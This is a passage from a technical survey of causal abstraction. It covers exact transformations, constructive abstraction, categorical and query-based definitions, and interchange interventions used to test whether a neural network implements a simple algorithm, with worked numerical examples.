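Suppose first that P(Z = 1) is 0.8 for both Y = 1 and Y = 2. The interventions do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 2) both become do(Y = high), and the consistency equation gives P(Z = 1) = 0.8 in both cases. The high-level mechanism for Z has 0.8 in its row for "high", and the mechanism for Y adds the probabilities of 1 and 2 to get the probability of "high".

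Now let P(Z = 1) be 0.8 for Y = 1 and 0.6 for Y = 2. The equation requires both

$$P_H(Z=1\,;\,do(Y=\text{high})) = 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad P_H(Z=1\,;\,do(Y=\text{high})) = 0.6 ,$$

so no exact high-level mechanism exists. An average would not help, as with the light and heavy smokers earlier. It can even fail for someone who only observes. If Y = 1 is three times as common as Y = 2 when X = 0, and the reverse holds when X = 1, then among cases with high Y the probability of Z = 1 is 0.75 for X = 0 and 0.65 for X = 1. Z still depends on X once we know the summary of Y, which a chain X → Y → Z rules out. (How large the error gets is a separate question.)

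The abstraction is exact again if the list contains only do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1), because neither intervention conflicts with 0.8. Whether that list is sensible depends on whether anyone will ever set Y to 2, which the definition leaves to the modeller to judge.

### Ninety-nine voters

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a larger example. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and its supporters can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, a bit for each vote, and the number T of votes in favour. Each vote depends on the advertisements and on noise. The high-level model keeps the advertisements and replaces the votes with the totals G₁, G₂ and G₃ of three blocks of 33 voters. It also replaces T with a bit T′ for whether the proposition passes (T > 49).

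In the low-level model, the intervention do(G₁ = 20) fixes the first 33 votes so that exactly 20 are in favour. Then T = 20 + G₂ + G₃, and the proposition passes if G₂ + G₃ is at least 30. In the high-level model, the intervention sets G₁ to 20, and the mechanism for T′ checks whether 20 + G₂ + G₃ exceeds 49, which is the same condition. The other two blocks vote as before in both models. If each of their 66 members votes in favour with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the proposition passes with probability about 0.81 in both models, up from 0.5 without the intervention.

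Any 20 votes in favour have the same effect on T, because T counts every vote equally. If one person's vote counted double, states with the same block total could have different effects on T, and the abstraction would fail. Reducing T to pass or fail loses far more information, but the abstraction still holds because nothing else in the model depends on T.

Fixing one person's vote has no counterpart in the high-level model. If voter 3 has to vote in favour, G₁ can still be anything from 1 to 33, and no do-intervention on the totals has that effect.

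### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformations allow too much. Any two unrelated deterministic models are exact transformations of each other if the noise in each is fixed so that only one outcome can occur, and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing. The consistency equation then holds when τ sends every state of one model to the single outcome of the other, and such a τ exists in both directions.

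Their first remedy is the uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution of the low-level noise, some distribution of the high-level noise makes the two models match. They prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a function from low-level noise to high-level noise under which the models agree for each value of the low-level noise, so the condition doesn't depend on probabilities.

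A second problem comes from the freedom to choose ω. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while in another neither variable affects the other. The first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Every allowed intervention then gives both variables the chosen value. With τ as the identity, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ in only one of them.

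Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention X = x corresponds to a high-level intervention Y = y if τ maps the set of all low-level states with X = x onto exactly the set of all high-level states with Y = y. In the voting example, fixing an advertisement, a whole block or T has a high-level counterpart under this rule, but fixing a single vote does not.

They also require τ to be surjective, which means that every high-level state summarises some low-level state. Without this requirement, one could take any model and add a switch that influences every other variable. The new model works as before when the switch is on, but can behave in any way when it is off. If τ sends each old state to the same state with the switch on, the equation holds, even though the new "high-level" model contains more detail than the original. A τ-abstraction satisfies all these requirements,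 and its map between noise values must also be surjective.

A short list of interventions can hide differences between the models, so a strong abstraction must also match every possible do-intervention on the high-level model. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a high-level model that has lost one of its causal relationships but still counts as an exact transformation, because the list contains too few interventions to reveal the loss.

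Finally, in a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own set of low-level variables, and these sets do not overlap. The map τ computes the value of each high-level variable from the values of the variables in its set, and may ignore some low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful notion in practice and conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from technical exceptions.

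Their example of a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels shows what can go wrong when sets overlap. The high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. For example, setting the upper count to 5,000 forces the left count to be at least 2,500. No low-level intervention can therefore fix one count and leave every value of the other possible. The model is still a τ-abstraction if interventions always set both counts together.

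The rule that derives ω from τ can also be too strict. Suppose the low-level variables are an object's mass, height and velocity, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix the mass at some positive value, every pair of energies remains possible, so the rule treats this as no intervention. But doubling the mass doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern avoid the problem by allowing only interventions that set all three variables.

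The same problem affects any variable that τ ignores. Suppose τ drops M from a chain X → M → Z and keeps X and Z. Fixing M leaves every combination of X and Z possible, so it counts as no intervention under the rule, and the consistency equation fails if M affects Z. Taken literally, Beckers and Halpern's definitions of strong and constructive abstraction therefore forbid dropping M, even though they regard all of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples as constructive. In the 2026 paper, Lorenz and Tull remove the problem by restating constructive abstraction so that it tests only interventions that fix the whole set of low-level variables belonging to each chosen high-level variable.

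### Whether these definitions are enough

The best argument for defining abstraction without category theory is that these definitions are concrete enough to test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Causal Abstraction* for research that tries to explain a neural network by a simple algorithm. A researcher can read and set every neuron in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the molecules in the atmosphere, so an experiment can refute the claim that a network implements a given algorithm. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because the networks they study are deterministic, and they show that every alignment consists of ignoring some variables, grouping others and merging values.

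Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and x₁ + x₂, and its output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues ignore the third unit and reduce the first two to one bit, which records whether x₁ ≥ x₂. The resulting algorithm outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ otherwise, and they present it as a constructive abstraction of the network.

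We can check this with an interchange intervention, which sets part of a model to the values it takes on a different input. On the input (5, 1), the network's first two units are 4 and 0, and the algorithm's bit is 1. If we run the network on (1, 2) with those two units held at 4 and 0, it outputs (4 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The algorithm, run on (1, 2) with its bit held at 1, outputs 1. So the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network, because the bit merges pairs such as (4, 0) and (1, 0) that have different effects on the output. The two agree on every input when nothing is held fixed, so only an intervention shows the difference. The definitions are precise enough to expose this mistake in a paper that advocates them.

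Categorical versions arose from the complaint that there are too many such definitions and no common account of how they relate. Rubenstein and colleagues require only that some ω exists, Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ, and Geiger and colleagues specify it along with τ in their general definition. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues against having a separate ω and uses one map for both states and interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends τ-abstraction to interventions that replace a mechanism without fixing its variable, and cites a survey of the many proposals for ordinary interventions.

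Beckers and Halpern's definitions form a sequence from weakest to strongest, but later variants change several choices at once, so it is harder to tell which implies which. Lorenz and Tull complain that the field has no unified formalism and no agreement on which notion suits which situation. Even for tiny models, the choice of definition can change whether one model counts as an abstraction of another. Dropping M from the chain X → M → Z gives an exact transformation as long as nobody intervenes on M. The result is also a constructive abstraction under Lorenz and Tull's definition, but not under Beckers and Halpern's.

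## Abstraction as a map between causal mechanisms

A constructive abstraction has to match every do-intervention on the high-level model. If that model has n mechanisms, one can intervene on 2ⁿ sets of variables, and each set has its own consistency equation. Comparing the two models one mechanism at a time would take only n equations. Category theory also motivates this approach, because a causal model is a functor and the standard way to compare two functors is a natural transformation.

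Fong used natural transformations in 2013 as maps between causal models on the same graph. That is enough for merging light and heavy smokers, where only the values change. If the graphs differ, the low-level model is a functor F_L on Syn(L) and the high-level model is a functor F_H on Syn(H), but a natural transformation is only defined between functors that start from the same category. So one first has to translate the diagrams of one model into diagrams of the other, and the direction of translation matters a lot.

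### Translating low-level diagrams upwards

Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, translate from the low level to the high level. They start from a graph homomorphism, which is a function φ that sends each low-level variable to a high-level one and each arrow X → Y to an arrow φ(X) → φ(Y). This gives a functor Φ : Syn(L) → Syn(H) that sends the box for Y to the box for φ(Y). The high-level model is a Φ-abstraction of the low-level one if there is a natural transformation α from F_L to F_H ∘ Φ. For a box f : X → Y, this means

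$$\alpha_Y\circ F_L(f) = F_H(\Phi(f))\circ\alpha_X .$$

The definition does not include a list of interventions, which Otsuka and Saigo count as an advantage over earlier definitions. They derive the interventions afterwards. An intervention on a high-level variable W corresponds to intervening on every low-level variable that φ sends to W, and α still relates the two models after the surgery.

Their numerical example has the low-level graph Y ← X → Z and the high-level graph U → W, and φ sends both Y and Z to W. The maps α are random here. For the first value of X, translating Y gives the first value of W with probability 0.56. Translating Z gives the same probability, and so does translating X and then applying the high-level mechanism. (For the third value of X, the printed tables give 0.31, 0.31 and 0.39, so they seem to contain a misprint.)

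However, one map turns Y alone into W and another turns Z alone into W, so W does not summarise the pair (Y, Z). The two results merely have the same distribution. Otsuka and Saigo's introductory example, total cholesterol, does not fit this pattern because LDL alone does not determine LDL + HDL. The box for heart disease does not fit either, because it has LDL and HDL as inputs and Φ turns both into total cholesterol, but the high-level box takes total cholesterol only once.

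*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* gives another example, in which a single high-level variable records all three variables of a chain A → B → C. The map α_A would then have to produce the whole triple from the value of A. Strictly speaking, φ does not exist here, because the arrow A → B would become an arrow from the merged variable to itself.

A random translation can encode the causal mechanism that the high-level model should describe. For a single arrow f : X → Y, let α_X be the channel F_L(f), let α_Y be the identity, and let the high-level mechanism return its input unchanged. The equation then holds for any table F_L(f), and cause and effect always agree in the high-level model. Otsuka and Saigo list this among the trivial cases.

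The definition works best for models that differ only in notation. Otsuka and Saigo call two models equivalent if every map in α is invertible. They prove that a map is invertible exactly when it relabels values, because permutations are the only stochastic matrices whose inverses are also stochastic. In their 2026 paper, Lorenz and Tull conclude that the approach is better suited to relating equivalent models than to relating a detailed model to a coarser one.

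### Translating mechanisms downwards

Englberger and Dhami turn the translation round. Their functor ι : Syn(H) → Syn(L) sends each high-level variable to a group of low-level variables and each high-level mechanism to a low-level diagram. One box can become a diagram of many boxes, so a high-level mechanism can summarise a complicated process. The abstraction map τ is a natural transformation from F_L ∘ ι to F_H, and its components have to be deterministic. For a high-level variable A, the equation is

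$$\tau_A\circ F_L(\iota(c_A)) = F_H(c_A)\circ\tau_{\mathrm{Pa}(A)} .$$

This equation compares "run, then summarise" with "summarise, then run" for a single mechanism, drawn as a box. Every diagram in Syn(H) is built from such boxes, so if the equation holds for each box, it holds for every diagram.

Total cholesterol now has a sensible translation. Let D be the diet and R heart disease. The functor ι sends total cholesterol, C, to the pair LDL ⊗ HDL, and τ_C adds the two numbers. The mechanisms become

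$$\iota(c_C) = (c_{LDL}\otimes c_{HDL})\circ\mathrm{copy}_D,\qquad \iota(c_R) = c_R .$$

The equation for C always has a solution, which is the distribution of the sum for each diet. The equation for R has a solution only if the risk of heart disease depends on LDL and HDL only through their sum, and it does not. The abstraction therefore fails at the mechanism for R, which a mismatch between the two joint distributions would not identify.

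Englberger and Dhami also describe which high-level graphs one can get from a given low-level graph. There are two permitted operations:

- merge two variables and give the merged variable all the arrows into or out of either one, as long as this creates no cycle;
- delete a variable that has at most one child and draw arrows from its parents to that child.

A variable with two children is a confounder, and one may not delete it. The earlier model with a hidden coin U and the arrows U → A, U → B and A → B shows why. Without U, the translations would have to be

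$$\iota(c_A) = c_A\circ c_U,\qquad \iota(c_B) = c_B\circ(\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_U) .$$

We can choose high-level tables that satisfy both mechanism equations. But the translated diagram for the whole model contains c_U twice, so A and B depend on separate tosses of the coin. The probability that A and B are both 1 is then 0.325 instead of the correct 0.425. To exclude such cases, Englberger and Dhami also require ι to embed the high-level diagrams that use each box at most once into the low-level diagrams with the same property.

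The graph operations can help when some causal relationships are unknown. Suppose the scientist in the smoking example replaces the tar variable with ten measurements of the lungs and does not know how they affect one another. If smoking affects cancer only through these measurements, and the hidden factor affects them only through smoking, then merging the measurements gives the front-door graph again. Englberger and Dhami prove that whatever Pearl's do-calculus derives on the merged graph also holds in the detailed model. Tara Anand and colleagues proved this for merging in 2023, and Englberger and Dhami's result also covers deletions. The proof uses Fritz and Klingler's test for independence. If removing some wires disconnects two parts of a high-level diagram, the corresponding parts of its translation are disconnected too.

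In this theorem, the merged variable stands for the full list of ten values. Replacing the list with its average is a further step that also requires the mechanism equations. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* connects graphical and functional abstraction by showing an equivalence between the class of clustered graphs and the class of constructive abstractions.

### Merged values with different effects

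The mechanism equation forbids merging two values that act differently on the next variable. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this a major limitation of most existing definitions. Englberger and Dhami have a second definition that covers some of the missing cases by reversing the natural transformation. Its components ε_A : F_H(A) → F_L(ι(A)) take a summary and return a random detailed value with that summary, so τ_A ∘ ε_A is the identity. The equation for a mechanism becomes

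$$F_L(\iota(c_A))\circ\varepsilon_{\mathrm{Pa}(A)} = \varepsilon_A\circ F_H(c_A) .$$

Take the earlier chain X → Y → Z, where "high" merges Y = 1 and Y = 2, and P(Z = 1) is 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Suppose that the two values always occur equally often. Then ε_Y turns "high" into 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, and the equation for Z gives

$$P_H(Z=1\mid\text{high}) = \tfrac12\cdot 0.8+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6 = 0.7 .$$

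The equation for Y requires, for every x,

$$P_L(Y=1\mid x) = P_L(Y=2\mid x) = \tfrac12\,P_H(\text{high}\mid x) .$$

X can therefore change how often Y is high, but not the mix of 1s and 2s. If the mix differs between X = 0 and X = 1, no choice of ε_Y works.

Englberger and Dhami call this an effect-focused abstraction because it groups the values of Y by how Y's causes affect them, whereas the first definition groups them by how they affect Y's children. An intervention that sets Y to "high" now means choosing between 1 and 2 with a fair coin. An experimenter who always chooses 1 will see a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

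Voters are a more natural example. Englberger and Dhami want to group people whom the advertisements affect equally, even if some were already more likely to vote yes. This works if each advertisement multiplies everyone's odds of voting yes by the same factor. Suppose one voter has odds of 1 and another 3. If exactly one of them votes yes, it is the second with probability 3/4. If an advertisement doubles the odds to 2 and 6, the probability is still 6/8 = 3/4. The advertisement affects the number of yes votes, but for a given number it does not change how likely each set of voters is to have cast them, so ε can restore the distribution of individual votes from the total.

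Because ε is random, it does not commute with copying, which matters when Y has two or more effects. Let Z′ be a second child of Y with the same table as Z. In the detailed model, both children receive the same value of Y, so given "high" they are both 1 with probability (0.8² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.5. In the high-level model, they are independent given "high", so the probability is 0.7² = 0.49. The gap is small here, but if Y = 1 always caused both effects and Y = 2 never caused either, the probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.25. So the effect-focused equations can hold for every mechanism while the high-level model still gives the wrong joint distribution.

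### Two diagrams from X to Y

Englberger and Dhami's main theorem states that a high-level model satisfies their first definition exactly when it matches every interventional distribution of the low-level model. The proof relies on the claim that, for any two sets of variables A and B, exactly one diagram from A to B uses each box at most once. That diagram's value would be P(B; do(A)).

Lorenz and Tull found a counterexample with two variables, which they published in February 2026. On the graph X → Y, there are two such diagrams from X to Y:

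$$c_Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_Y\circ c_X\circ\mathrm{discard}_X .$$

The first diagram applies the mechanism for Y to the given value of X. The second discards that value, samples a new value of X and applies the mechanism to that. Neither diagram repeats a box. In the earlier model, where X is a fair coin and Y = 1 has probability 0.8 or 0.4 depending on X, the first diagram gives these two probabilities, and the second gives 0.6 for either input. Only the first diagram represents the effect of an intervention on X.

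The diagrams that use each box at most once also do not form a category. For example, c_X and id_X ⊗ c_X each contain one copy of c_X, but their composite contains two.

Lorenz and Tull repair the definition by using network diagrams instead. This rules out the second diagram, because its discarded X and its fresh X are not copies of each other. Uniqueness then holds, provided every box has a path to an output. The main theorem still fails in one direction, because a model can match every interventional distribution without any suitable functor ι. The repaired definition therefore covers only some constructive abstractions.

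The do-calculus result appears to hold. Anand and colleagues independently proved the part about merging, and deleting a variable with a single child cannot give two remaining variables a new hidden common cause.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* has no publicly listed revision since its original version of 6 October 2025. Englberger and Dhami's next paper, *One Model to Rule Them All* (2026), instead addresses how to glue together causal models that share a subsystem or a common abstraction.

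### Deleting a shared cause

Lorenz and Tull use a small example to show what the repaired definition leaves out. The low-level graph has the arrows W → Z, Z → X and Z → Y. The high-level model drops Z and has the arrows W → X and W → Y. No values change, so τ is the identity. Write e : W → Z, c : Z → X and d : Z → Y for the low-level channels. The high-level mechanisms then have to be c ∘ e and d ∘ e, and the two models give these channels from W to X and Y together:

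$$\begin{aligned}
\text{low-level:}\quad & (c\otimes d)\circ\mathrm{copy}_Z\circ e\\
\text{high-level:}\quad & (c\otimes d)\circ(e\otimes e)\circ\mathrm{copy}_W .
\end{aligned}$$

The low-level model computes Z once and copies it, whereas the high-level model in effect computes Z twice. If e is deterministic, both computations give the same value and the channels are equal. They remain equal under interventions on X and Y, so this is a valid constructive abstraction.

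Let Z be a fair coin flip independent of W, and let X and Y both copy Z. X and Y always agree in the low-level model, but only half the time in the high-level model. Each mechanism equation still holds, because X and Y each have the right distribution on their own. No other choice of high-level tables fixes this, because a model with only the arrows W → X and W → Y makes X and Y independent given W. If W has a mechanism of its own, one can merge Z into W instead of deleting it. This works even though Z is independent of W, because the merged variable includes the value of Z.

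Even the deterministic case does not satisfy Englberger and Dhami's definition. Their syntax is the free Markov category, where the translated diagram contains two boxes for Z while the low-level diagram contains one. The two diagrams have equal values, but no rule of the syntax turns one into the other. Lorenz and Tull's counterexample to the main theorem is the special case where Z is a constant and W is absent.

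### The graph conditions

Lorenz and Tull call a constructive abstraction mechanism-level if it comes with a functor ι that meets two conditions. The first is the mechanism equation, which compares probabilities. The second is an equality between diagrams. For every set S of high-level variables, if we open the high-level network diagram at S and translate the result with ι, we must get the low-level network diagram opened at the variables that the alignment π assigns to S.

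The first requirement is rarely the obstacle. In any constructive abstraction, opening all the parents of X already gives an equation of nearly this form. The second depends only on the graphs and on π. For each high-level variable X, let N(X) be the set of low-level variables with a directed path to π(X) that avoids π(Pa(X)). These are the variables whose mechanisms one needs in order to compute π(X) from its high-level causes, and they include π(X) itself. (Lorenz and Tull write α(X).) The alignment is

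- simple if N(X) contains no variable from π(Y), whenever X and Y are different;
- extra-simple if N(X) and N(Y) have no variable in common, whenever X and Y are different;
- full if, for every X, each low-level variable assigned to a parent of X has a directed path to π(X). (Parents that are inputs of the model are exempt.)

Their Theorem 51 states that a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when its alignment meets the condition for the chosen syntax:

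| Syntax | Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Free Cartesian category | simple | the mechanism for X recomputes a variable that an intervention on Y should have fixed |
| Free Markov category | extra-simple | two mechanisms both contain the same low-level box |
| Free cd-category | extra-simple and full | a box remains whose output nobody uses |

The theorem assumes that every high-level variable with a mechanism is also an output, and that every low-level input can take at least one value. At most one ι is suitable, so whether an abstraction is mechanism-level depends only on π and τ.

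In the example with Z, N(X) is {X, Z} and N(Y) is {Y, Z}. The alignment is simple but not extra-simple. If all the low-level channels are functions, the Cartesian syntax applies, and its copying rule makes the two diagrams equal. The abstraction is then mechanism-level.

In an intermediate case, e is a function but c and d are random. The models still match under every intervention, but the alignment is not valid in the Markov syntax, and the Cartesian syntax is unavailable because it does not allow random mechanisms. One could instead declare only the box for Z deterministic. Lorenz and Tull mention that a syntax can include extra equations of this sort, but they do not pursue the idea.

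An abstraction that is not simple fails in all three syntaxes. Suppose the low-level graph has an arrow Y → X, but the table for X has the same row for every value of Y. A high-level model without the arrow matches every intervention, but the abstraction is not mechanism-level because N(X) contains Y. A failure of fullness is milder because it matters only in the cd-syntax, where one cannot erase an unused box. For example, merging all ten lung measurements breaks fullness if one of them has no directed path to cancer.

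The Markov syntax lets Lorenz and Tull describe mechanism-level abstractions without mentioning interventions. Besides the n mechanism equations, the only requirement is that ι respects inputs and outputs and sends the network diagram of the whole high-level model to a network diagram of the low-level one. Together, these conditions imply all 2ⁿ consistency equations for interventions.

It is unclear how much one gives up for this. The model of ninety-nine voters in three blocks is extra-simple, since each vote belongs to one block. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest is at least simple. Neural networks are deterministic, so they would need only simplicity, but even that is hard to satisfy in a densely connected network. Suppose the high-level model is a chain of three variables, and the alignment places them in three successive layers but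 ignores one unit in the middle layer. There is then a path from the first variable's units through the ignored unit to the third variable's units, so the alignment is not simple. The abstraction can still be constructive if the ignored unit makes no difference to the third variable.

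## Abstraction as a map between the questions a model answers

Comparing two models mechanism by mechanism doesn't take their intended use into account. A health service that needs the average effect of a treatment can accept a coarser model than a court that has to decide whether the treatment harmed one patient. In the 2026 paper, Lorenz and Tull include intended use in the definition of abstraction by giving each model a list of questions, called queries. Two models only have to agree on those queries, and mechanism-level abstraction is then a special case.

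### Queries and their answers

Xia and Bareinboim's paper *Neural Causal Abstractions* has a small example that suits all the definitions. A cancer drug comes in two doses, a month apart. The variables are whether a patient is wealthy (R), takes the first dose (A), takes the second dose (B) and recovers (Y). Half the patients are wealthy, and the other mechanisms are as follows:

- wealthy patients take the first dose with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.2;
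- wealthy patients who took the first dose take the second with probability 0.8, and everyone else with probability 0.2;
- wealthy patients who took both doses recover with probability 0.9, and everyone else with probability 0.1.

The high-level model replaces A and B with one variable X, which is 1 if the patient took both doses and 0 otherwise.

The answer to a query is a channel. For example, the answer to the query Do(A, B) is a channel with inputs A and B and output Y. It describes how recovery depends on the two doses if someone sets both. In the detailed model, this channel is a table of four rows, in which Y = 1 has probability 0.5 after both doses and 0.1 in the other three cases.

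A signature of queries consists of types, which here are the variables, and named queries, each with lists of input and output types. These generate a free category **Q**, just as the boxes of a graph generate Syn(G). A model now has two functors. The functor F from Syn(G) to FStoch gives the mechanisms, and ⟦−⟧ from **Q** to FStoch gives the answers. Since **Q** is free, we can specify ⟦−⟧ by choosing a finite set for each type and a channel for each query.

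The answers usually come from the mechanisms. The query Do(A, B) has a diagram |Do(A, B)| in Syn(G), namely the network diagram opened at A and B, and its answer is the value of that diagram:

$$⟦q⟧ = F(|q|) .$$

Lorenz and Tull call such queries abstract. The query do(A = 1, B = 1) is concrete because it contains particular values, for which Syn(G) has no boxes. Lorenz and Tull did not count opening a model as an intervention in their 2023 paper, but it is an ordinary query here.

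To compare the two models, let π(X) be the pair A, B, and let π leave R and Y alone. The abstraction map τ_X sends (1, 1) to 1 and the other three pairs to 0. Now take a high-level query with inputs S and outputs O, and a low-level query with inputs π(S) and outputs π(O). The consistency equation is

$$\tau_O\circ Q_L = Q_H\circ\tau_S .$$

Here Q_L : π(S) → π(O) is the low-level model's answer, and Q_H : S → O is the high-level model's. The function τ_S turns low-level input values into high-level ones, and τ_O does the same for outputs. For a list of variables, τ acts on each entry separately. Every τ must be a surjective function. Both sides of the equation are channels from π(S) to O. The equation is the same square as before, with queries in place of mechanisms.

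For the high-level query Do(X), the equation requires Y = 1 to have probability 0.5 when X is set to 1, and 0.1 when X is set to 0. It can hold only because the three pairs that τ_X merges into X = 0 all give Y = 1 the same probability, 0.1. A high-level model that keeps wealth as a variable satisfies the equation. In this model, X = 1 has probability 0.8² = 0.64 for wealthy patients and 0.2² = 0.04 for the rest, and Y = 1 has probability 0.9 for wealthy patients with X = 1 and 0.1 for everyone else.

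Suppose the researchers also drop wealth and keep only an arrow from X to Y. They can match the joint distribution of X and Y exactly by setting P(X = 1) = 0.34, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.853 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1. But 94% of the patients who took both doses are wealthy, so 0.853 mostly reflects the recovery rate of wealthy patients. The smaller model therefore predicts that 85% of patients would recover if everyone took both doses, when the true rate is 50%. It abstracts the detailed model for observational queries, but not for Do(X).

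### Downward and upward

In a downward abstraction, π acts on queries as well as types. It is a functor from **Q**_H to **Q**_L that sends each high-level query to one low-level query, for example Do(X) to Do(A, B). The maps τ form a natural transformation from ⟦−⟧_L ∘ π to ⟦−⟧_H, which means that the consistency equation holds for every high-level query.

This direction is awkward for concrete queries. The intervention do(X = 0) has three low-level counterparts, since a patient can miss the first dose, the second or both. In the voting example, over 573 million ways of fixing the votes in a block give a total of 20. A map from high to low would have to pick one counterpart. An upward abstraction instead has a partial map ω from low-level queries to high-level ones, and the consistency equation holds with Q_H = ⟦ω(q_L)⟧ whenever ω(q_L) is defined. The map is partial because some low-level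 queries have no high-level counterpart. For example, do(A = 1) on its own matches no do-intervention on X. The map is also surjective, so at least one low-level query maps to each high-level query.

One gets an upward abstraction from a downward one by feeding in values. Suppose a high-level query has the inputs S and Z, and let s be a value of π(Z). Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\tau_O\circ Q_L\circ(\mathrm{id}_{\pi(S)}\otimes s) &= Q_H\circ(\tau_S\otimes\tau_Z)\circ(\mathrm{id}_{\pi(S)}\otimes s)\\
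&= Q_H\circ(\mathrm{id}_S\otimes\tau_Z(s))\circ\tau_S .
\end{aligned}$$

The first step uses the consistency equation of the downward abstraction, and the second uses the interchange law. So ω sends the low-level query with value s to the high-level query with value τ_Z(s), and it reaches every high-level value because τ_Z is surjective. This is Lorenz and Tull's Proposition 18. In the drug example, the proposition turns the single equation for Do(X) into four equations, one for each row of the table.

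For finite sets, an upward abstraction also gives a downward one, but only if ω covers every value, because a channel is determined by its rows. In the earlier chain X → Y → Z, τ merges two values of Y that affect Z differently. Leaving out do(Y = 2) allows an upward abstraction, but there is no downward abstraction for Do(Y), because that query includes Y = 2.

Lorenz and Tull think downward abstraction is more basic. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)* describes it as simply a functor between queries together with a natural transformation. They find that nearly every named notion of abstraction is at heart a downward one, and that the usual upward version follows by supplying values. The exceptions are exact transformations in general and abstractions that spread a concept over many variables. Lorenz and Tull suspect that other authors work with upward abstractions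 because they think in terms of particular interventions and are not used to open models.

This seems right for neural networks, where a researcher can set any neuron to any value. It is less convincing for medicine or economics, where restricting the list of interventions is often essential, as it was for Rubenstein and colleagues. Only the upward kind can express an arbitrary list.

### Earlier definitions as choices of queries

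Several earlier definitions turn out to be the same definition with different queries:

| Queries | What one compares | Resulting notion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, from inputs to outputs | behaviour without interventions | equal input-output behaviour |
| A list of interventions | the outcome of each one | exact transformation |
| Do(S), for every set S of variables with mechanisms | the response to every possible setting | constructive abstraction |
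| Interchange queries | the response to values taken from other runs | interchange abstraction |
| Counterfactual queries | several worlds that share their noise | counterfactual abstraction |

For exact transformations, the signature has only two types, "in" and "out", and one query from "in" to "out" for each intervention on the list. The answer to a query is the channel of the whole model after that intervention. An exact transformation is the same thing as an upward abstraction between such signatures (Lorenz and Tull, Proposition 22). If the models have no inputs, the consistency equation becomes τ ∘ P_L^i = P_H^{ω(i)}, which is Rubenstein and colleagues' condition. Because all the outputs form one type, τ can mix them freely, and a high-level variable need not correspond to particular low-level ones.

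Lorenz and Tull also define a strong version. It requires that every high-level variable with a mechanism is an output, that the list of high-level interventions contains every do-intervention, and that doing nothing at the high level corresponds to doing nothing at the low level. The low-level interventions can be of any kind.

For constructive abstraction, the types are the variables themselves. Theorem 25 states that a constructive abstraction is the same as a downward abstraction between do-queries, provided π sends the high-level inputs to all the low-level inputs. Beckers and Halpern explicitly require different high-level variables to have disjoint sets of low-level variables. The definition of a downward abstraction does not include this requirement because it follows from the functor. The query that sets every high-level variable with a mechanism has inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and any inputs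 of the model, so π has to send it to a low-level do-query whose inputs are π(X₁), …, π(Xₙ) and the low-level model's inputs, all in one list. A do-query never lists the same variable twice, so the sets cannot overlap.

Feeding in values gives the familiar form of constructive abstraction, in which ω sends do(π(S) = s) to do(S = τ(s)).

### Values that the network produces

A large group of neurons has too many settings to try them all, since even twenty neurons with two values each have over a million. Researchers therefore usually set the neurons to values taken from another run of the network, as in the interchange interventions described earlier.

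To write this as a query, let M_S be the model's channel from its inputs V to the variables S, with all other outputs discarded. For disjoint sets S₁, …, Sₙ with union S, the interchange query is

$$\mathrm{Inc}(S_1,\dots,S_n) = \mathrm{Do}(S)\circ(\mathrm{id}_V\otimes M_{S_1}\otimes\dots\otimes M_{S_n}) .$$

It has n + 1 copies of the model's inputs. The first is for the run that receives the intervention, and each of the others is for a run that supplies the values of one set S_j. An interchange abstraction is a disjoint alignment for which all these queries are consistent.

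To compare this with constructive abstraction, take a single set S, write L and H for the two models, and omit the subscripts of τ. The condition is

$$\tau\circ\mathrm{Do}_L(\pi(S))\circ(\mathrm{id}\otimes L_{\pi(S)}) = \mathrm{Do}_H(S)\circ(\tau\otimes(H_S\circ\tau)) .$$

The models also have to agree when nobody intervenes, so H_S ∘ τ = τ ∘ L_{π(S)}. Substituting this on the right gives

$$\tau\circ\mathrm{Do}_L(\pi(S))\circ(\mathrm{id}\otimes L_{\pi(S)}) = \mathrm{Do}_H(S)\circ(\tau\otimes\tau)\circ(\mathrm{id}\otimes L_{\pi(S)}) .$$

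Because of the last factor on each side, this equation only has to hold for values of π(S) that the low-level model produces on some input. Removing that factor from both sides gives the equation for constructive abstraction.

An abstraction can be consistent on every interchange query without being constructive. Suppose a network has an input bit X, two hidden units H₁ and H₂ that both copy X, and an output Y = H₁ + H₂. In the high-level model, a bit Z copies X, and Y = 2Z. Z represents the two hidden units together, and τ sends (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1. The network produces only these two pairs from its inputs, so every interchange query is consistent. But setting the units to (1, 0) gives Y = 1, while the high-level model can only give 0 or 2, so no choice of τ(1, 0) makes the abstraction constructive.

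If H₁ and H₂ belonged to two separate high-level variables instead, one could take H₁ from a run on X = 1 and H₂ from a run on X = 0, and the test would include the pair (1, 0). So interchange queries can create new combinations of values across high-level variables, but not within one.

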